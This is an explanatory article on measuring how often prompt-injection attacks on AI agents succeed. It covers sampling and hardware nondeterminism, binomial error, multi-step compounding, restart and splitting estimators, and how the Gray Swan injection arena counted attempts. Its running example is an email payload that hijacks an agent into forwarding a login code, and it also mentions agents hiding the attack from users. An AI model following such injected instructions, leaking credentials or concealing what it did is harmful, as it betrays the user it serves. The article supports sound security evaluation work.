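# Measuring how often attacks on AI agents succeed, with repeated trials and adequate samples

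## Why the same attack on the same agent gives different results

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Agents read a lot of material that strangers can write. This exposes them to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in an email, web page or file rather than in the user's request. A single test is a poor measure of how often such attacks succeed, because an agent that ignores a malicious email on one run may act on the same email on the next.

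Suppose a user asks an agent with access to their mailbox to summarize the week's messages, and one message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward a login code to an outside address. The attacker's text is the payload. A scenario consists of the user's request, the place where the payload sits, and the harmful action that counts as success for the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the scenario as the basic unit of the test and counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. A rollout is one complete run of the agent, from the request to its last action, and the trajectory is the record of its steps. Each rollout with a payload in place is one attempt. If the agent forwards the code in three out of ten attempts, the attack success rate (ASR)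 is 30%.

CAISI warns that an agent may produce different results when a user gives it the same task twice. The differences can be large. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of office workflows for agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times. These scores measure useful work, but whatever makes them vary can also make an agent forward the login code in one run and not in another.

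### Where the differences come from

The most familiar source is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here qᵢ is the probability of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The software then draws a token at random from this distribution. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next actions. At a temperature of 1, the leading action has a probability of 64%, so more than a third of draws select another action. The leading action's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. In the mailbox example, one draw can determine whether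 the next tool call opens another message or forwards the code, and a small early difference can grow over later steps.

A tester who runs an open model can fix the random seed, or set the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). With commercial models this is often impossible. Developers in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quote an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is available. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports and that have no effect if sent. An ignored setting is worse for a tester than an error message, because a script that sets the temperature to zero runs without an error and the model still samples its tokens at random.

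Setting the temperature to zero, where that is possible, suppresses the variability of ordinary use. For that reason, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) put each of 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times at the software's default temperature of 0.8, while noting that deterministic decoding is useful as a control. A temperature of zero can also change the average result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times in each configuration. With the same surrounding software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, whereas Devstral-2 solved about 63.5% at either of its two settings. For some models, then, results at temperature zero don't show how the agent performs at higher temperatures, and an attack success rate could shift in either direction.

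If the seed and every other input to the run are fixed, ten rollouts are one observation repeated ten times. Even one more newsletter in the inbox changes the text the model reads and may change the outcome.

Even with greedy decoding, runs often differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model server groups incoming requests into batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds up the numbers for each request. This shifts the token scores slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

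*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, measured the effect by sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A smaller check in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight produced a different text, starting at token 58. This shows that the effect occurs, but not how often.

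Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, also varied the hardware. They used greedy decoding throughout and tested twelve combinations of graphics processor type (two), number of processors (two or four) and batch size (three). The largest standard deviation in accuracy across the twelve was 9.15 percentage points, for a small reasoning model running in the common 16-bit format BF16 on AIME'24, a small set of competition mathematics problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared on both sets.

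The two groups agree about rounding but disagree about what changes the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines replies that the operations a model uses to produce text repeat exactly when the batch is the same, and that the batch changes with the load on the server. In its experiment, which supports this, all 1,000 texts came out identical when the software's results did not depend on batch size. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds even after some optimisation on a benchmark job that normally took 26. A tester with a private server can remove this noise, but one who rents a model through a shared service cannot. Removing it helps in replaying an incident but does little for estimating how often an attack succeeds, because the deployed agent will run under whatever load its provider has.

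A whole agent's success rate varies at least as much from run to run at temperature zero as it does with ordinary sampling. Across the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points at the recommended temperatures and 1.0 to 1.8 at zero. In one pair of runs at zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then chose different words, and one run broke the code while the other repaired it.

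The agent's surroundings change too. New mail arrives, a search returns its results in another order, a web page has a new headline, or a service times out. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists latency, rate limits and unstable responses among the causes of variation, along with the test software's own rules for retries and timeouts. A tester can control most of this by using a copy of the mailbox and having the tools return recorded answers. Resetting the copy between runs is different from freezing its contents. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) ran each injection 50 times, each time in a new container (an isolated software environment), so that nothing carried over from one run to the next. This kind of reset doesn't make the test less realistic unless the deployed agent keeps a memory between tasks. Freezing the mailbox does, because the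 result then holds for only one arrangement of messages, with the malicious email always in the same place and surrounded by the same messages.

Some tests use a second language model to play the user who answers the agent's questions, or to stand in for a tool. That model also samples its words, so its replies can vary between runs. A tester can replace it with a script, but a script cannot answer questions its writer did not foresee. Fixed replies also make the test less like deployment, because real users vary their wording, although a simulated user only approximates that variation. The combined effect of these sources of variation is not always large. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its full test three times, each with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent, and found that task success rates had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6.

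The attacker can also add randomness. A fixed malicious email adds none, but in many tests a model writes the payload or an automated search looks for one that works. *Divide and Inject* (2026) repeated two such searches from three random starting points on four models, using the same 81 pairs of task and attack goal each time. The standard deviation of the ASR ranged from 0.7 to 3.8 points for one search method and from 1.9 to 5.8 for the other. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), a model conducts the attack as a conversation, and three identical repeats gave standard deviations between 0 and 11.5 points. The paper attributes all of this variation to the attacker's side of the dialogue, but identical repeats alone cannot prove that, since an agent that samples its replies would also vary. The groups of tasks also look small. Runs of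 10%, 10% and 20% produce a mean of 13.3% with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, as in one of the paper's results, so one extra success in ten tasks would explain that spread. A tester can remove the attacker's randomness by saving a payload and replaying it, but the result then applies only to that payload, and a real attacker may use a better or worse one.

The last source of variation is the grader, the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A program that checks whether the login code left the mailbox returns the same verdict every time, but a language model reading the trajectory may not. When *MM-ToolSandBox* ran its model judge three times over the same stored trajectories, the success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, about the same as in the full repeats, though with the models in a different configuration. The grader exists only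 in testing, so a tester can make it deterministic without losing realism, provided that its verdicts are also correct.

How much results vary between runs depends on the system under test. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) sent identical attack requests in three separate runs, with five calls for each of 510 cases. The injected text raised the average probability of the attacker's chosen action by 0.0427, 0.0425 and 0.0428, and in 506 cases the action came up equally often in the runs compared. But the model in that test picks a single action from a declared set, which leaves far less room for divergence than a long rollout does. Evaluators therefore need to measure the variation for each agent by repeating the attack.

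### The attempt as a biased coin

A tester can count successes without knowing which source of randomness decided a given run. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a chat model as a chain in which the attacker draws a prompt, the model draws a response, and a judge returns 1 or 0. The paper treats the whole chain as a Bernoulli trial, which is like tossing a possibly biased coin that lands on "success" with some probability p, where p is not known in advance.

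Each rollout of the mailbox attack is like a coin toss, where p is the probability that the agent forwards the code. This probability depends on the model, settings, tools, mailbox, payload and grader, so changing any of them can change p. If the tester replays one payload, p is the probability that this payload succeeds. If an attacking model writes a new payload for every attempt, p is the average probability of success over all the payloads it might write.

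When p stays the same from toss to toss and no toss influences another, the number of successes k in n attempts follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence with k successes and n − k failures, and the fraction in front is the number of such sequences. The two conditions can fail in practice. An agent may remember the previous attempt, a provider may update the model halfway through the test, or an attacker may revise the payload after each refusal. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* uses fresh containers, which guard against the first of these problems.

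Suppose the true p for the malicious email is 0.2, so that on average the agent forwards the code in one of every five rollouts. A tester who makes ten attempts will see one of the following results.

| Successes in ten attempts | ASR the tester would report | Probability of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 30% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 40% | 8.8% |
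| 5 or more | 50% or more | 3.3% |

The correct figure of 20% is the most likely result, but fewer than a third of such tests produce it. In about 11% of them (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107), the attack never succeeds, so the tester could report no successful attacks on an agent that gives away the code one time in five. About 3% of the tests would put the rate at 50% or higher. The results vary this much even when every tester runs the same test correctly on the same agent.

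The standard error puts a single number on this spread. An attempt scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent attempts has that variance divided by n, and the standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.2 and ten attempts, the standard error is 0.126, or 12.6 percentage points, which is more than half the rate being measured. It falls to 4 points with a hundred attempts and 1.3 with a thousand. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. For a given n, the error is largest at p = 0.5. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* uses 50 repeats for each combination of task, model and payload, so the standard error for each combination is at most 7.1 points.

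The formula requires p, which is unknown, so testers usually substitute the observed success rate. This works well enough when there are plenty of successes and failures, but not when there are no successes. Zero successes in ten attempts give an estimated p of 0 and a standard error of 0, as though ten runs had proved the attack impossible. But according to the table, a coin with p = 0.2 has about a one in nine chance of producing the same result.

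## How chance accumulates over a long run

In the biased-coin model, a whole rollout is one toss. But the agent makes dozens of choices during a rollout, and the attack may depend on several of them. A longer run can make the attack less likely to succeed if the attacker needs every step to go right, or more likely if the attacker needs only one.

Suppose the mailbox attack has five steps. The agent must open the malicious email, treat its text as an instruction, search for the login code, copy it and send it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For k steps with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the probability is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, which decreases with every step that isn't certain to succeed.

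The more attacks an agent encounters, the more likely it is that at least one will succeed. Suppose an agent reads 50 web pages, each carrying a payload that independently has a 1% chance of working. The probability that all 50 fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 39.5%. For n pages with the same chance p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

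| Steps or pages | Attack that needs every step, at 90% each | Attack that needs one success, at 1% per page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 59% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39.5% |

Both effects can occur in one run. An attack that needs five steps, each with a 40% chance of success, works about 1% of the time. But if an agent encounters that attack on 50 pages, and each encounter is an independent attempt, the attack works at least once in about 40% of runs.

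Agents that engage with an attack often do not complete it. In *ANGLER* (2026), web agents engaged with injected pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attack reached its goal in only 17.1%. For content meant to distract the agent, the figures were 47.0% and 17.8%. If no attack succeeded without engagement, roughly a third of engagements led to a completed attack. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than average at both stages, with 83.3% engagement and 42.3% completion on pop-ups.

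Extra chances also help the attacker, but only up to a limit. *AgentLAB* (2026) varied the number of turns an attack could take, and the success rate of one type of attack on a Qwen model levelled off at about 90% by the third turn. If every turn had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 90% after three turns would rise to 99% after six. The plateau suggests that some cases resist the attack however many turns it is given, although these attacks build on earlier turns and are not simple repeats.

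An attacker's chance of success over many tries also depends on how much progress a failure erases. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) model a task as a chain of milestones and compare a rule that sends the agent back to the start after a failure with one that lets it keep every milestone it has passed. Suppose there are three milestones, each with a 5% chance of success per try, and the attacker has 20 tries in total. If every failure erases all progress, the attacker needs three successes in a row, which happens about 0.2% of the time. If progress survives, any three successes are enough, and the chance is 7.5%. An agent's memory can preserve an attacker's progress. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) planted a malicious rule in agents' memories, then gave them up to five harmless question-answering tasks before triggering it. The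 attack's success rate showed no consistent decline.

### When one step depends on another

The 39.5% figure assumes that each page is an independent trial. Suppose instead that one run in ten is susceptible throughout, with a 10% chance of a successful attack on each page, and that the other nine are immune. The average is still 1% per page. Over 50 pages, an attack succeeds in 99.5% of susceptible runs (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) and in none of the immune ones, so the overall rate is about 10%. Most of these successes happen early, with the rate already at 8.8% after 20 pages.

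These two agents have the same average, but a tester can tell them apart by recording the result for every page. In 1,000 runs of 50 pages, each agent would follow about 500 payloads if every run continues after a success. Those successes would be spread over about 395 runs if pages are independent, but over only about 100 runs, at around five each, if there is a susceptible minority.

Dependence has the opposite effect on an attack that needs several steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two steps and a hidden condition that holds in a fraction r of campaigns. When it holds, both steps succeed, and otherwise both fail. A tester who tries each step separately in fresh campaigns finds a success rate of r for both and multiplies them to predict r² for the whole attack. The true rate is r, so if r is 10%, the tester predicts 1% and understates the rate tenfold. Multiplying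 is still correct if each step's rate comes from runs that passed the earlier steps.

The steps of a run are likely to depend on one another because the agent rereads its own earlier text at each step. If it starts by accepting the email's instruction, its later steps build on that acceptance. An early plan also affects later steps, since an agent that decides to read only subject lines may never see the payload. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests whether differing plans explain inconsistent results by feeding information from earlier runs into later ones and checking whether the agent behaves more consistently.

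The chance per page may also change during a run. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of position by placing the payload in the output of an early or late tool call across the same 20 scenarios. If the rate depends on position, a tester has to replace (1 − p)ⁿ with the product of the attack's chances of failure at each position.

### What it means for variance to compound

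Researchers often say that variance compounds over a long run, and this is true of the path an agent takes. An agent that chooses among four actions at every step has four possible paths after one step and over a million after ten. As the steps add up, its files, notes and open pages can differ more and more from one run to another.

An attack, however, either succeeds or fails, so the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and never exceeds 0.25. In the chain where each step succeeds 90% of the time, the variance is 0.09 after one step, 0.24 after five, and 0.11 after twenty. By fifty steps it is 0.005, because the attack almost always fails. Adding steps therefore makes the outcome less predictable only while it moves the success rate towards one half.

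Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, give a formula for this growth under independent errors, εT(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹, where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. The formula is an upper bound on the variance. For a 10% error rate, it peaks at 0.39 at around ten steps, although the variance of a yes/no outcome cannot exceed 0.25. The actual variance peaks between six and seven steps, where the chance of success is 50%. Khanal and colleagues add that correlated errors push the variance higher. That can happen in very long chains, but in the five-step example perfect correlation would raise the success rate from 59% to 90% and cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.09.

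In their experiment, ten open models attempted 396 tasks three times under each of two kinds of surrounding software, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. Their "variance amplification factor" measures differences between tasks. It divides the variance of success rates across long tasks by the variance across short ones. The factor was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle tier. A strong model that solves nearly all the short tasks and only some of the long ones will get a high factor even if it never gives two different results on the same task. A tester therefore shouldn't use the factor to predict how much repeats of one attack will vary.

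*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency of outcome relative to the largest variance possible at the agent's accuracy. It separately scores whether runs use the same types of action in the same order. For example, two runs can take quite different steps and still both forward the login code.

### Where identical runs diverge

Repeated runs of the same task diverge almost immediately. In ten repeats of 500 coding tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview, the median was token 5 at a temperature of 1 and token 56 at zero. For a Qwen model, it was token 9 at a temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at zero. These first differences all fell within the first 1% of the trajectory. Most are probably harmless rewordings, but in one pair that split after 93 tokens, one run searched a single file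 that it had guessed, while the other searched a whole directory and found the right place to make the fix.

Total scores varied much less than the paths did. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Averaging over 500 tasks hides much variation in individual tasks, but less than one might expect. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 31.4% chance of success on every task, the standard deviation of its score between runs would be 2.1 points. The observed figure was 1.0, which implies that many tasks had the same outcome in nearly every run.

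Bjarnason and colleagues argue that longer runs will amplify variance, but they did not vary the length of the tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues come closer to testing this. They ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each question from GAIA, a set of problems for agents with tools. On the two easier levels, 34% to 44% of the variation came from differences between repeats of the same question. On the hardest level, where tasks may need any number of actions, that share rose to 70%. For GPT-5 it rose from about a quarter to 37%. The levels also differ in difficulty, so the rise may not be due to length alone. Nor does a larger share mean a larger amount of variation. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of the hardest questions correctly, so the total variance on that level was just 0.06.

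Even the spread of intermediate states doesn't always keep growing. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) ran the same model inside different surrounding software and compared the beliefs it reported after 1 to 20 steps. In one comparison, the distance between those beliefs rose from 0.404 after one step to 0.494 after eight, then fell to 0.479 after twenty. In another, it fell from 0.436 to 0.413. Parts of this measure were near their maximum, which could hide further growth, and changing the software is a larger intervention than repeating a run. The result is still evidence against assuming that every early difference keeps growing.

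### Restarting a run from a saved step

A tester can find where the variation enters by saving a run at a given step and sampling many fresh continuations from there. The saved state must include the conversation, the files and the condition of every tool. The fraction of continuations in which the attack succeeds estimates V, the probability of success given everything that has happened so far.

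Let Y be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let Vₜ be the value of V at step t, which differs from run to run. The variance of the outcome then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(Vₜ) + E[Vₜ(1 − Vₜ)]

The first term on the right-hand side is the variance that the first t steps have already settled, and the second is the variance that later steps will decide. Suppose that half of all runs open the malicious email by step ten and then forward the code 40% of the time, while the other half never open it. The overall rate is 20% and the total variance is 0.16. At step ten, V is 0.4 in half of the runs and 0 in the rest, so the settled part is 0.04 and the open part is 0.12. Early differences accumulate in the sense that, as t increases, the settled part can only grow until it accounts for the whole 0.16, while the total doesn't change.

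Estimating V takes many continuations. With eight continuations from a state where V is 0.4, the standard error is 17 percentage points. The tester has to subtract this sampling noise before treating differences between saved states as real.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied the method to coding agents that failed ordinary tasks. They ran a Qwen agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. They studied failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, where luck clearly mattered. For each run, they rebuilt the agent's environment by re-executing its commands in a new container, checked that the outputs matched the record, and let the agent continue with a new random seed. They first ran eight continuations from every fifth step, then narrowed the search wherever V fell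 sharply.

Across 47 failed runs and 15,576 continuations, the largest single drop in V came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The step that caused the drop usually looked harmless. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step six and settled on the wrong part of the program, and successes fell from 9 of 32 continuations to none of 32. Reading the transcript was a poor substitute for running the experiment. When four language models marked the first mistake in these runs, only 7 of their 162 labels matched the step with the largest drop.

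Often no single step was decisive. Shen and colleagues classed 17 of the failures as cliffs, where one step accounted for at least half of the loss, and 30 as gradual erosion. When they simulated their own search on the measured curves, it picked the exact step only 28% of the time. The procedure also required many continuations, an average of 331 per run, and they could rebuild only 70 of 94 trajectories because some commands printed different values each time. A restarted agent has only its remaining steps, and 31% of continuations ran out, so some late drops reflect a shortage of steps rather than a bad decision. The same procedure can be used for attacks if the tester counts the attacker's successes instead of the agent's, but the decisive steps in attacks may not come equally early.

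### Estimating rare outcomes by splitting

Restarts can also reveal outcomes that rarely occur in ordinary repeated runs. Suppose the agent opens the malicious email in 10% of runs, looks for the code in 10% of those, and sends it in 10% of those. The attack then succeeds once in 1,000 runs on average, and a tester who makes 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no success.

Multilevel splitting, which *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces back to the 1950s, breaks the rare event into more common stages. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) sets out the procedure. The tester starts N₀ runs and keeps those that reach the first stage. Each survivor becomes R₁ copies, which continue independently until they reach the next stage or fail, and so on through m stages. If Nₘ copies reach the end, the estimated probability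 is:

p̂ = Nₘ / (N₀ × R₁ × … × Rₘ₋₁)

In the mailbox example, 200 runs would produce about 20 opened emails. Running ten copies of each gives 200 continuations, and the agent looks for the code in about 20 of them. Ten copies of each of those give another 200, and the agent sends the code in about 20. The estimated success rate is 20 / (200 × 10 × 10), or 0.001. If all the saved states at a stage are equally likely to lead to a successful attack, the standard error is about 37% of that rate. Direct testing would need around 7,400 full runs for the same precision, compared with 600 partial runs here.

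Some saved states may be more likely than others to lead to a successful attack. Copies of one run share its history, so if only one of 20 surviving runs is susceptible, most of the final successes will descend from it. The estimate is still correct on average, but it varies more from one test to the next, and treating the 20 successes as independent would overstate its precision. Adding more starting runs reduces this variation much more than making more copies of the same run.

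Fixing the stages in advance, such as "opened the email", avoids a problem described in *SCARCE* (2026), which applies a related method to language models. If thresholds are set from the same samples used to estimate the probabilities, the running estimate depends on its own history. *SCARCE* adds a statistical correction for this. Attacks on agents have natural stages that can be fixed in advance, but work on chat models has had to construct them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches over prompts for increasingly severe responses, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works with a model's internal activations.

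Importance sampling is an alternative when a useful intermediate stage is hard to define. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed, samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and weights each result by how probable it was under the original model. The estimate can be very unstable if the altered model rarely produces some failures that the original produces. The weights also require output probabilities from both models, so a tester with only a chat interface cannot calculate them.

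### Prefilled conversations and whole tasks

Many security tests skip the early part of the run. The tester writes or records a conversation up to the point where the agent reads the payload, and the model continues from there. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition that worked this way. Every attempt has the same history, so such a test estimates V at one chosen state and excludes all variation from earlier in the run.

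In the earlier example, a test that starts with the malicious email already open would give an attack success rate of 40%, while a test of the whole task would give 20%. Both rates are correct. The prefilled test is cheaper to run, but it measures only how the agent behaves after reading the payload, while the whole-task test also accounts for the chance that the agent reads it at all. The prefilled test removes the upstream variation, yet the variance of a single attempt rises from 0.16 to 0.24, because 40% is closer than 20% to 50%, where the variance is highest.

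A prefilled history can also mislead in its content. If another model or a human wrote it, it may include actions the agent would never have chosen, or omit an early suspicion that would have protected it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raise the same concern about starting agents from prepared milestones, and they cite work by Højmark and others in which milestone-based estimates sometimes understated success on the whole task. A tester can reduce this risk by running the whole task many times, recording how often the agent reaches the payload, and restarting from a sample of the states in which it did. In the mailbox example, the agent would open the email in half of the full runs, and multiplying that by the 40% success rate from the restarts gives the 20% rate for the whole task.

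## Deciding what counts as one attempt and one success

In the mailbox example, the same email succeeded 40% of the time when the run began with the message already open and 20% of the time over the whole task. Other parts of the definition can change the rate by as much or more, and a tester who settles them after seeing the results can pick whichever figure looks best. Before the first run, the tester therefore has to decide what the attacker knows, which action counts as harmful, how many attempts the attacker gets, when the attempts stop, and what total the successes are divided by.

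*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) divides the attacker's knowledge into access to the model and knowledge of the task. An attacker may be able to inspect the model's weights or only see its replies. An attacker who knows that the user will ask for a weekly summary can write an email for that request, but one who emails a thousand strangers needs a payload that works whatever they ask their agents to do. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) also separates attackers who know which defence is in place from those who don't, and bases claims of robustness only on tests with attackers who do.

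The harmful action needs a definition that leaves little to judgement. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* counts an attempt to open a remote connection as a success only if the agent establishes the connection and the secrets on the machine are read. With looser definitions, the results depend more on the judge. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two automated judges scored 14,560 runs of an agent. The first classified 5.6% of runs as full successes and 2.0% as partial compliance, while the second classified 5.3% and 7.3%, so the share of runs with any compliance was either 7.6% or 12.6%.

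A precise definition of success can also be wrong. Shaw audited a benchmark that recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what it did with the tool. Many of the user's own tasks needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and queried a database for the user could still count as hijacked. On 258 recorded attack runs, this rule gave an ASR of 21.7%. When Shaw also checked the content of each tool call, the rate was 1.2%, so 53 of the 56 apparent successes were false.

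The stopping rule can bias the reported success rate because a lucky start can end the test early. Suppose the true success rate is 20%, and a tester repeats the attack until it works once, then reports one success divided by the number of attempts. One test in five ends after a single attempt with a reported rate of 100%. The reported rate averages about 40% over many such tests, twice the true rate. A tester can avoid this bias by fixing the number of attempts in advance, or by adding up successes and attempts across many such tests before dividing. Sequential tests, which account for early stopping in their calculations, are another option.

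The last choice is whether to calculate the success rate per attempt or per scenario. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each, the rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per scenario. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that "attack success rate" sounds like a share of attacks, but many published figures are the share of attack goals that the attacker reached, often after many tries at each.

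### Four designs that all repeat the attack

Testers use the phrase "repeated attempts" for at least four designs, which estimate different things.

| Design | What changes between attempts | What the results estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun one payload | Only the randomness of the agent and its surroundings | How reliably this payload works |
| Draw payloads from a fixed set | The payload, picked at random from the set | The average success rate of the payloads in the set |
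| Restart an automated search | The search's random starting point, and so the payload it finds | How well this search method does with its budget |
| Let the attacker revise after each response | The payload, in light of the agent's earlier responses | The chance that a whole campaign of a given length succeeds |

The same agent can produce very different attack success rates depending on how the emails are chosen and what counts as one attempt. Suppose an attacker could write ten different emails, one of which works half the time while the other nine never work. A tester who reruns a single email will find a rate near 50% or exactly 0%, depending on the email. Emails drawn at random from the ten will succeed 5% of the time on average. If an automated search finds the good email in three restarts out of ten, the emails it produces will succeed 15% of the time on average. If an attacker works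 out from the agent's replies which email is promising and uses it from the third attempt onwards in a campaign of ten, the chance that at least one of those eight tries succeeds is 99.6%.

Hofer and colleagues distinguish between restarting the search for a payload and rerunning a finished payload. For each of 80 pairs of user task and attack goal, they ran a search four times from different random seeds, then tried each resulting payload six times on the agent. In their most effective search, one language model writes payloads, another scores the agent's responses, and the most promising payloads are revised. Against GPT-5, payloads written for a specific task and payloads meant to work across tasks had similar ASRs, 4.5% and 4.7%. But the task-specific attacks succeeded at least once within the four attempts on about 14% of the pairs, and the general ones on 30%.

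The result of a restarted search also depends heavily on the attacking model. When Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write the general payloads instead of the larger GPT-5, the attack success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. A low rate from such a test may mean that the agent is robust or that the attacking model is weak.

When the attacker revises the payload after each response, the attempts are not independent and don't share one probability of success. Early payloads are guesses and later ones build on what the attacker has learned, so the share of successful attempts averages over payloads of quite different quality. The unit to repeat is then the campaign, meaning the whole sequence of attempts. Ten campaigns of 100 revisions each provide ten independent observations, even though the agent has run 1,000 times. To estimate how often campaigns succeed, the tester has to start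 each one without anything the attacker learned in the others.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan shows how much the choice of unit matters. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (Dziemian et al.), 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks, for a prize pool of $40,000. The organisers excluded four pilot-round scenarios from the results by model, so those results cover 37 scenarios for most models.

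Participants had more information than most real attackers. They read the whole prepared conversation before writing the payload, and they knew which tool call they had to provoke. The agent then responded once, possibly with several tool calls. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if it passed two checks. A program checked that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model checked that the agent's final message did not reveal the attack. The second check lowered success rates substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the second check.

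The organisers distinguished chats from submissions. In a chat, a participant tried a payload and saw the agent's response. If the response looked promising, the participant could submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate is therefore 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission.

The higher figure mostly reflects the participants' choices. They saw the outcome before deciding what to submit, so they submitted attempts that already looked successful. A more cautious group would have produced a higher rate against the same models. Dziemian and colleagues rightly divide by chats to report the ASR. That rate has a smaller flaw because it counts the 203,954 unsubmitted chats as failures, although no judge looked at them. If 1% of those chats would have passed, the true rate would be 3.9% instead of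 3.2%.

Counting scenarios instead of attempts makes an even bigger difference. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with an ASR of 0.5% over about 12,000 chats, yet participants found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, had an ASR of 8.5%, and participants broke it in all 37. The ASR measures how often an attack from this crowd worked, whereas the share of scenarios broken can only rise as a competition goes on. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace until the end, so participants might well have broken Opus 4.5 in more scenarios if the competition had run longer.

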